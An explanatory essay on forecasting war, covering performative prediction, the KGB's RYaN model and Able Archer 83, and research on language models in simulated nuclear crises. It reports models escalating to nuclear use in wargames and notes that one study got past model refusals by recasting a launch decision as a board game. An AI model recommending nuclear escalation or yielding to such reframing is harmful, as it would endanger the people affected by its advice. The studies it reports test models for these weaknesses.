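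A warning can be right even if the crisis passes. Iran may have planned an attack in 2022 and called it off when its target went on alert, and Serbia may have withdrawn because Washington had noticed. We can't tell from the public record whether either explanation is right. The official warnings also came without probabilities or deadlines, so nobody can score them the way they can score forecasts from VICO or Polymarket.

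## Can a warning of war help to cause one?

A scorer would record the 2022 warning of an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia as a false alarm, even if the Saudi alert prevented the attack. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because rain falls whether or not anyone predicts it. A forecast about people can change what they do, an effect researchers call performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself.

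A warning of war can help prevent one by bringing in mediators, or help cause one by persuading a frightened government to attack first. Other forecasts also affect what they predict. When an app reports light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and fill it, making the forecast wrong. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, which helps make the forecast come true.

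Suppose that 100 crises each have a 60% chance of war, and that mediators cut the chance to 10% whenever a published forecast reaches 50%. A forecaster who publishes 60% every time will see ten wars instead of 60. Their Brier score will be 0.34, worse than if they had always published 50%, although the warnings prevented 50 wars. Publishing 10% is no better, because the mediators then don't intervene and 60 wars break out. A model that learned from each round's results would swing between the two forecasts, and both would be wrong.

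No published number can be right in this example because the response jumps at 50%. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern in 1954 by proving that if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after publication. For example, if mediators work harder as the forecast rises, so that the chance of war is 60% minus half the forecast, a forecast of 40% produces a 40% chance of war.

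### The pre-emption threshold

Suppose a government fears that its rival is about to attack. Waiting and suffering the first blow would cost it 100, in whatever units it measures harm. Striking first would make war certain but cost only 40, because the strike would destroy some of the rival's forces. If $p$ is the probability that the rival will attack, waiting costs $100p$ on average, so striking first is cheaper only if

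$$100p > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4$$

Suppose striking first brings a loss of 40, and a war that comes after waiting brings a loss of 100. If the true probability of war is 30%, waiting brings an average loss of 30, so the government should wait. If a machine puts the probability at 45%, waiting appears to bring an average loss of 45, so the government strikes and a 70% chance of peace becomes a certain war. Over ten such crises, striking each time would mean ten wars and a total loss of 400, while waiting would lead to three wars on average and a total loss of 300.

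An error of this size makes little difference under ordinary scoring. If the government always waited, a forecaster who said 45% every time would score 0.23 on the Brier scale, against 0.21 for one who correctly said 30%. If the government strikes, nobody can detect the error, because the rivals that would have kept the peace are now at war too. A model trained on these results would predict that such crises always end in war.

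The table compares the pre-emption case with the two kinds of prevention. Each entry is the chance of war if the forecast on the left is published.

| Published forecast | Mediators respond gradually | Mediators respond only at 50% or more | Government strikes first above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
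| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecasts that come true | 40% | None | 30% and 100% |

In the last column, forecasts of 30% and 100% both come true. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second a perfect 0, so anyone who chose between the models on accuracy alone would pick the one that causes the war. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can become accurate by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

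The threshold for striking first also depends on how well a country could survive an attack. If protected missiles and submarines reduce the harm from being struck first from 100 to 60, the threshold rises to 67%, and a mistaken forecast of 45% would not prompt a strike. Someone must still judge how great those harms would be, because the forecast gives only the probability of an attack.

### When both sides have a machine

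Now suppose that the rival has a machine as well, faces the same costs, and will also strike if its forecast exceeds 40%. The first government, A, must consider the chance that B's machine will misread A and trigger an attack that B would not otherwise have launched. If B has a 30% chance of attacking for its own reasons, and its machine has a probability $q$ of raising a false alarm in the remaining cases, the total chance of attack is

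$$0.3 + 0.7q$$

If B's machine has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the total is 37% and A waits. If the rate is 15%, the total is 40.5% and A strikes. This can happen even if A's own machine is perfectly accurate, because the danger comes from the possible error in B's. If B knows that A has made this calculation, B can expect an attack and will strike first if it can. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

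Precautions can lead to the same result. Suppose both sides' forecasts put the chance of war at 35%, and each time one side raises its alert level, the other side's forecast rises by three percentage points. After each side has raised its alert level twice, both forecasts stand at 41%. The machines correctly detected preparations for war, even though both governments were only trying to protect themselves.

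In the United Nations University's *Governing the Invisible* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns of "endogenous risk loops", in which AI systems that predict conflict also make it more likely, for example when a defence model heightens perceived threats. He offers no data, but a Soviet system from the 1980s shows how such a loop could form.

### The KGB's computer

The KGB, the Soviet security service, called the project RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes the project's computer model in detail. In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The model went into use in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic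 data, based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 enough to be safe from an American first strike and thought 70 would give a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. In a partly censored passage, the board adds that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks of crossing that line. However, the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and it called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear".

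RYaN's 40 meant that Soviet power was 40% of American power, whereas the 40% in the pre-emption example is a probability. The model never estimated the chance of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, and they had no past nuclear attacks to test that assumption against. Soviet economic decline could therefore look like a growing American threat even if nothing had changed in Washington. The board suspected that the number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

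The second part of RYaN was a worldwide search for signs of an attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorted these signs into areas such as politics, intelligence work and civil defence. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the catalogue, including activity in the White House parking lot. Agents also had to watch for blood drives, museums evacuating artefacts and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB told its East German counterparts that the indicators were "objective" and hard to manipulate, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

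Even if the indicators were objective, the reporting was not. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks whether or not they had news. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent whatever they could find. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters also praised the station's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. Because the reports rarely gave context or sources, officials in Moscow could not tell that some of the intelligence came from newspapers.

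If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in any given fortnight of peacetime, about 15 would appear in an average fortnight. The indicators could help predict an attack only if many more of them tended to appear before one, and Moscow seems to have collected alarming reports without asking how common such signs were in peacetime. The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

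The computer model's results may themselves have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters, according to a 1988 American intelligence estimate quoted by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The American analysts who raised this possibility had no Soviet document showing it.

### Did RYaN bring the world close to war in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The board found that the Soviet military reacted more strongly than to earlier exercises. Units moved nuclear weapons from storage sites by helicopter, and aircraft stood ready to take off within 30 minutes. The board concluded that Soviet commanders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but admitted that it was hard to tell how worried they were.

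In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles argues that the world did not come close to nuclear war. He uses archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was still a research project at the time and could not have raised the alarm.

| | Advisory Board, 1990 | Miles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| State of RYaN in late 1983 | A model in use since 1979, with monthly reports to the Politburo | A research project, with no final list of indicators until 1986 |
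| Soviet alert | Unusual, and similar to measures seen only in real crises | Limited, and partly due to the 7 November national holiday |
| End of the alert | By 11 November | 9 November, when the exercise moved on to nuclear strikes |
| Leaders' view | Some genuinely feared an American first strike | Tension was high, but they did not expect an attack |
| Main evidence | American intelligence files, defectors and more than 75 interviews | Archives in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, and interviews with former officials |

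The two accounts of RYaN may partly describe different things, since the model that compared Soviet and American power could have been running while the KGB was still designing a system to analyse the indicators. Miles quotes the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, who said a month before the exercise that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be taken. Some officials distrusted the whole approach, including Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence and considered it a waste of time.

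Miles's strongest evidence is the Politburo's response. It held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Warsaw Pact intelligence already knew the exercise's script, and a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Miles also traces most accounts of a near-war to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, who remembered an alarming telegram that researchers have not found in the archives.

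Some uncertainty remains because the KGB's archives are still largely closed and several of the denials come from former officials speaking years later. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was also too ill to attend meetings. He had told a KGB conference in May 1981 that Washington was actively preparing for war, but two months later, Miles found, he told East Germany's security chief that the United States was "not willing to start a war". The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for 12 years to have the board's report released, considers the report the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

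The evidence fits a limited alarm, in which the KGB and some military units took precautions that the Politburo did not treat as a prelude to war. There is little evidence that a computer nearly started a war. The documents most clearly show a feedback loop between Moscow and its own spies, who supplied the alarming reports that headquarters had asked for.

That loop could have grown worse when American intelligence saw Soviet air units go on alert. General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. If he had advised the opposite, Soviet agents would have had real preparations to report. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

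The Soviet Union's own machines had produced a more direct warning six weeks earlier, on 26 September, when its satellite system signalled a launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected an attack would have been slower to dismiss it.

An unreliable alarm can still justify a small precaution, as Mueller and Rauh argued about civil wars. The board recommended that analysts estimate how likely each explanation of a rival's behaviour is and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. If a war would do 100 times as much harm as a reassuring gesture that would prevent it, the gesture is worth making whenever the chance of war exceeds 1%, far below the 40% needed to justify a first strike. The United States had already made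 one such gesture by keeping President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

### Warnings that lead to nothing

Governments often do nothing about a warning of war. The Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* attributes this partly to a lack of political will. It adds that officials often switch on warning systems only when a crisis is imminent, when they can do little but try to calm it. The systems also tend to detect protests and violence better than underlying causes such as food price shocks or falling trust in the state.

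The American response to the Soviet war scare is an example. In June 1984 the intelligence officer responsible for warning sent the director of the CIA a memorandum on the evidence, which the director forwarded to Reagan. Two months later, the official intelligence estimate repeated almost word for word its earlier judgement that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board found that warning specialists often lost such arguments to experts on the Soviet Union, partly because many of the warning specialists were military officers on two-year postings.

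Leaders also have a political reason to ignore warnings. If one alarm in 12 is correct, as with Mueller and Rauh's early model of civil war, a leader who ignores every alarm will look sensible 11 times out of 12. A leader who pays for prevention and sees no war cannot show that the money achieved anything, because the country would probably have stayed at peace anyway.

Better forecasts alone will not solve this. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Germany concluded that advances in analysis must be accompanied by changes in institutions, according to CCEW's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025). Researchers and officials discussed the problem again at a conference in Stockholm in June 2026. One theme of the organisers' report, the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), is whether the field is finally closing the gap between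 warning and action.

Measuring how many wars early warning prevents would be slow. The fairest test would be to send governments a random half of the alarms, withhold the rest, and compare the results. Mueller and Rauh's early model would flag about 41 of 190 countries a year, of which about one in 12 would go on to have a civil war. If warnings halved that share, researchers would need roughly 520 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 25 years. During that time, they would have to withhold warnings from half of the countries the model rated most at risk.

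## How do AI systems, and the people they advise, behave in simulated crises?

Defence ministries are exploring whether language models could help governments decide how to respond to a warning. Researchers cannot test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they place models in simulated ones, as leaders or as advisers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models ran invented countries named after colours. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for a full nuclear attack. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this incoherence matters less today than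 whether coherent models also escalate.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn had three steps.

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
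2. It forecast the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different, from 30 options between complete surrender and strategic nuclear war.

Both sides moved at the same time. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised it by up to three steps.

The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side chose "limited nuclear use" or a higher option on the scale. That figure probably overstates how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher options are only threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for signals and threats. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule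 twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. If deadlines made no difference, its six losses would include all four no-deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline scenarios were also more frightening. In one, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

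### What the rules reward

After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won the game by building a big enough lead in territory. A model that proposed a ceasefire would therefore have lost territory faster than one that held firm, and got nothing in return.

In the $100 dispute, both sides could do better by settling because a war would destroy $40. In Payne's game, fighting wears down both armies, but the final score leaves out those losses, and one side's gain is the other's loss. No settlement could leave both sides better off than fighting, so the game has no bargaining range. It can show how models fight, but not whether they would find a peaceful deal if one existed.

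Payne suggests that training may make models better at escalating than at giving way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler, though incomplete, explanation. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory.

He also answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War strategists. Each model played both sides and kept its own style, and the three behaved very differently in the same setting. The setting therefore did not determine their choices, but it could still have made all three more aggressive.

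### One model, three results

Two other studies also tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a non-nuclear one. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, a launch would bring immediate victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. It did not mention civilians. The study ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times, for a total of 3,240 runs.

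Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took the opposite approach. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They wrote 151 short scenarios, half of them about crises, and asked eight models to choose from a list of responses, with no score and no winner. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

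| Study | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to a written crisis | Used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Win territory over as many as 40 turns | Reached nuclear use, or a threat ranked above it, in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% with one |
| Touchent | Win in one move against a helpless enemy | Launched in 100% of English runs |

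The rows count different things, and a long game gives a model many more chances to go nuclear than a single question does, but the gap is too wide for these differences alone to explain. By choosing the right test, someone could support almost any answer about whether GPT-5.2 is dangerous in a crisis.

Small changes within a test can also change the results. When the armed country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, telling the model to reason only in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Touchent suspects the reason is that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs whatever the language.

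In the CSIS study, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An earlier benchmark from the same partners, covering foreign policy in general, also found that models differed widely and that their advice depended on which country they were advising.

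The models may also treat these exercises as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A high launch rate in the game may therefore be weak evidence of what the same model would tell a president. The workaround also suggests that an official could get past a refusal by describing a real crisis as a game.

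The main test by Jensen and colleagues also limited the models to a fixed list of options that left out conditional offers, which are a large part of real diplomacy. In a small follow-up where the models could reject the whole list, they did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed cooperating on conditions.

The newest models in these studies date from around the start of 2026, and AI companies have since replaced them. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation. One useful experiment would be to replay Payne's game with the same models and prompts but a score that also deducts points for the losses war causes.

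### Did better forecasts win games?

Unusually, the models in Payne's game had to forecast their opponents' moves before acting. Payne measured each forecast by its distance from the opponent's actual choice, on a scale where all-out conventional war is 100 and strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
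| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 33% |

The models ranked in the same order for forecasting accuracy and for wins, but with only three models, the rankings would match by luck one time in six. The scale also hides the mistakes that matter most for predicting the outbreak of war. If a model forecast limited sanctions and its opponent began artillery exchanges and air strikes, the forecast would be only 40 points out and would count as accurate.

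Individual games suggest that good forecasting helped only under some conditions. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint but stayed restrained anyway, so a better forecast would not have helped. With a deadline, it suddenly became aggressive, and opponents who had come to expect caution misjudged it. On the second-last turn of one game, Claude was close to victory and forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini noted that an opponent's repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still forecast restraint.

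These failures resemble the statistical systems' trouble with new wars. A forecast based on past behaviour works until that behaviour changes, and the prospect of defeat can change it.

### Would people have played differently?

The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so sharply about such questions that a fair comparison would need many experts. Payne compares his models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He concedes that real leaders' restraint may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet been severe enough to break it.

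The best direct comparison is still a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the people. Touchent quotes milder wording from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The models tested are now several generations old, so the study establishes little about how current ones compare with people.

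Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce data about models, not people. Wargames exist to study how people reason under pressure, so replacing the people removes what is being studied. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests models against bargaining theory, also does not claim that models mirror human leaders. Payne, who calls his subject machine psychology, largely agrees. He thinks simulations can inform strategy only if researchers first check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

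Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Strategists have published much about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggerated threats but not the doubts, so the incentive to misrepresent would also distort the training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

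Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that the problem is worse when a language model also referees the game, because the model then determines both what a country attempts and whether the attempt works. Matlin accepts using such games to test AI systems for weaknesses, but opposes using them to inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

### People who receive the advice

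An advisory model can do harm only if people follow its bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested for automation bias and aversion to AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for up to ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, and said whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse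 to it, while those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%).

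The cadets gave more weight to advice described as well tested, although in the experiment it was no more likely to be right than other advice. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust advice when they have reason to. But the description alone swayed them, so confident sales claims might do the same.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and they seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with that answer. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier pictures and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it apparently did not exclude the rounds in which the advice matched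 the first answer.

Neither experiment shows how ministers would treat advice about a war. Identifying an aircraft takes seconds and has a right answer, and the cadets were students earning a few bonus points. The experiments also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they overlooked a danger the machine had missed. The second error matters for conflict forecasting because forecasting systems perform worst in countries that have long been at peace.

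A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better forecasts could therefore make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, since officials who have seen a system succeed repeatedly have less reason to check its next forecast.

### Advice when time is short

Checking whether a model's advice is consistent takes time, because staff must ask the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a particular crisis and something milder in the rest. Staff with time to ask only once might assume the model always gives the answer they received. If they asked five times, they would get both kinds of answer about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 67%). Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start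 a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information, which would leave them even less time to check.

Armed forces already use AI to save time. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps used a system called Maven to find targets with 20 people, about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. If one officer had approved the first day's 1,000 or more targets one after another for 24 hours, they would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Planners had presumably chosen many of the targets beforehand and shared the work, but at that pace most of the judgment has to come before the final approval.

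People under pressure do not always defer to a machine. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. An officer with only a few seconds to decide cannot check whether the machine is right.

The Israeli army's Lavender system, which recommended targets in Gaza, shows another way that advice becomes a decision. Early reports said officers had only seconds to judge each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If a commander allows strikes on anyone the system rates above 80%, officers may still approve each strike by hand, but the commander made the main choice when setting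 the threshold, before knowing any of the cases. A government would be making the same kind of choice about a war if it agreed in advance to strike first whenever its forecast of an attack passed 40%.

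## What does a decision on war need besides a forecast?

A rule to strike first when the forecast probability of war reaches 40% depends on the forecast, an estimate of the harm from waiting or striking, and an assumption that nothing short of a strike would lower the risk. The leaders of a government that adopted the rule would also have to answer for the result.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide any decision into four parts. Data are what people or instruments have observed, and prediction is using them to estimate missing information. Judgment is deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and action is carrying out the choice. In a crisis, the data might be satellite images of troops on a border, and the prediction might be a 30% chance of invasion. Judgment would include deciding how many lives to risk for the territory.

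*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) compares this to bread and butter, since people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. A foreign ministry that receives a monthly probability of war for each of 190 countries gets 2,280 numbers a year, and someone must decide which of them justify an envoy, a loan or a military alert.

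People can sometimes make that judgment once and let a machine apply it many times. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that some medical diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment. But doctors treat diabetes and depression differently from patient to patient, so a correct diagnosis does not determine the treatment.

### Why war is a hard case

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

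| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Decisions on whether to go to war often lack both good data and an agreed goal. New wars between states are rare, so forecasters have few past cases to learn from, and governments hide the facts that would help them most. Ministers, generals, allies and voters often disagree about the goal. Enemies make both problems worse. If a machine becomes good at one task, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the task, for example by inventing new tactics, planting false data or attacking public support for the war.

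Part of this argument has become outdated since 2020. People and machines have the same few wars to learn from, and AI systems now forecast world events in general about as well as the best human forecasters. Sparse data alone therefore no longer gives people an advantage, and the case for leaving these decisions to them has to rest mainly on judgment.

Comparative advantage, which Goldfarb and Lindsay use to divide the work between people and machines, also fits software badly. A surgeon who types faster than the hospital's secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary, because the surgeon's hours are limited. A program can run in many copies at once, so it need not leave one task to people just because it does another even better.

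### How bad would each outcome be?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants military planners to use AI models that estimate how China would respond to each American option. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he gives a hypothetical example in which the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The table adds the losses that two imaginary advisers assign to each response.

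| China's response | Chance | Loss, first adviser | Loss, second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan | 68% | 10 | 10 |
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear strike on the base in Guam | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Average loss | | 36.8 | 22.8 |

If both advisers value destroying the base at 30, the first will oppose the strike and the second will support it. They accept the same forecast but disagree about how much worse an attack on Hawaii would be than one on Guam, and a more accurate model would not resolve that disagreement.

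The forecast still matters. If the chance of a strike on Hawaii were 1% and the chance of no response 21%, the first adviser's average loss would fall to 26.8, and both advisers would support the attack. Nobody can check whether 1% or 2% is right, because there is no record of similar crises to compare the estimates with.

Officials can put rough numbers on their goals. A US State Department office used forecasting tournaments to help decide how much to spend on technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. CNAS (2017) reports that the forecasts had the most effect when they contradicted the office's consensus and when officials combined them with a method for quantifying intangible goals.

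In a dispute with another state, writing those numbers down is risky because a rival that stole the file would learn the government's reservation price and could demand everything above it.

### Would sending troops deter or provoke?

Most forecasts of war estimate what will happen, not what would happen if a government acted differently. Suppose a neighbour is massing forces on an ally's border, and a well-calibrated machine forecast puts the chance of war at 30%. In half of such crises, the ally's protector sends troops. All of this could be true in three very different situations.

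| Effect of troops | War if troops go | War if troops stay at home | Correct forecast before the protector decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deter | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| They make no difference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| They provoke | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The protector should send troops in the first case and keep them at home in the third, but both cases have the same 30% forecast and the same long-run Brier score of 0.21. Even a flawless record of such forecasts would not help the protector choose.

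Sending troops can increase the losses an invader would suffer. But a rival that is massing forces because it fears an attack may see the new troops as confirmation that one is coming. A rival may also attack before the troops arrive if it expects them to shift the odds against it, as a declining state does in Powell's account of commitment problems.

Past crises can make sending troops look harmful, because governments tend to send them where they expect trouble. Suppose that troops always halve the risk of war, from 60% to 30% in a dangerous crisis and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. If governments send them to 80 of 100 dangerous crises and 10 of 100 mild ones, war will follow in about 27% of the crises with troops and 19% of those without.

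| | Crises with troops | Wars | Crises without troops | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Mild | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 90 | 24.5 (27%) | 110 | 21 (19%) |

War is more common where troops were sent, even though they halved the risk wherever they went. A model trained on this record would correctly treat a deployment as a warning sign, but a government that took this as advice would keep its troops at home. A prediction market on whether war will follow if troops are sent would have the same flaw, because traders would account for the danger that prompts a deployment as well as the deployment's effect.

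Researchers could find the true effect if they could compare equally dangerous crises, but governments judge the danger partly from secret intelligence that researchers don't have.

Courts have a similar problem with software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out that setting a higher bail because of such a prediction can make reoffending more likely. Researchers can measure that effect because courts handle enough defendants. Very few crises resemble one another closely, so the effect of acting on a forecast of war is much harder to measure.

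Peters is right to want a separate forecast for each option. But he also calls the situations he has in mind "largely unprecedented", so a model would have little evidence on how China responds to attacks on its bases.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a more modest use of language models, which is to repeat simulated crises, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times to see when they lead to nuclear use. The paper says: "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." Such runs might reveal a danger that planners had overlooked. But if 30% of them ended in nuclear war, that figure would describe the model and its instructions, not the odds of a real war. Earlier wargames showed how much the rules can change the results.

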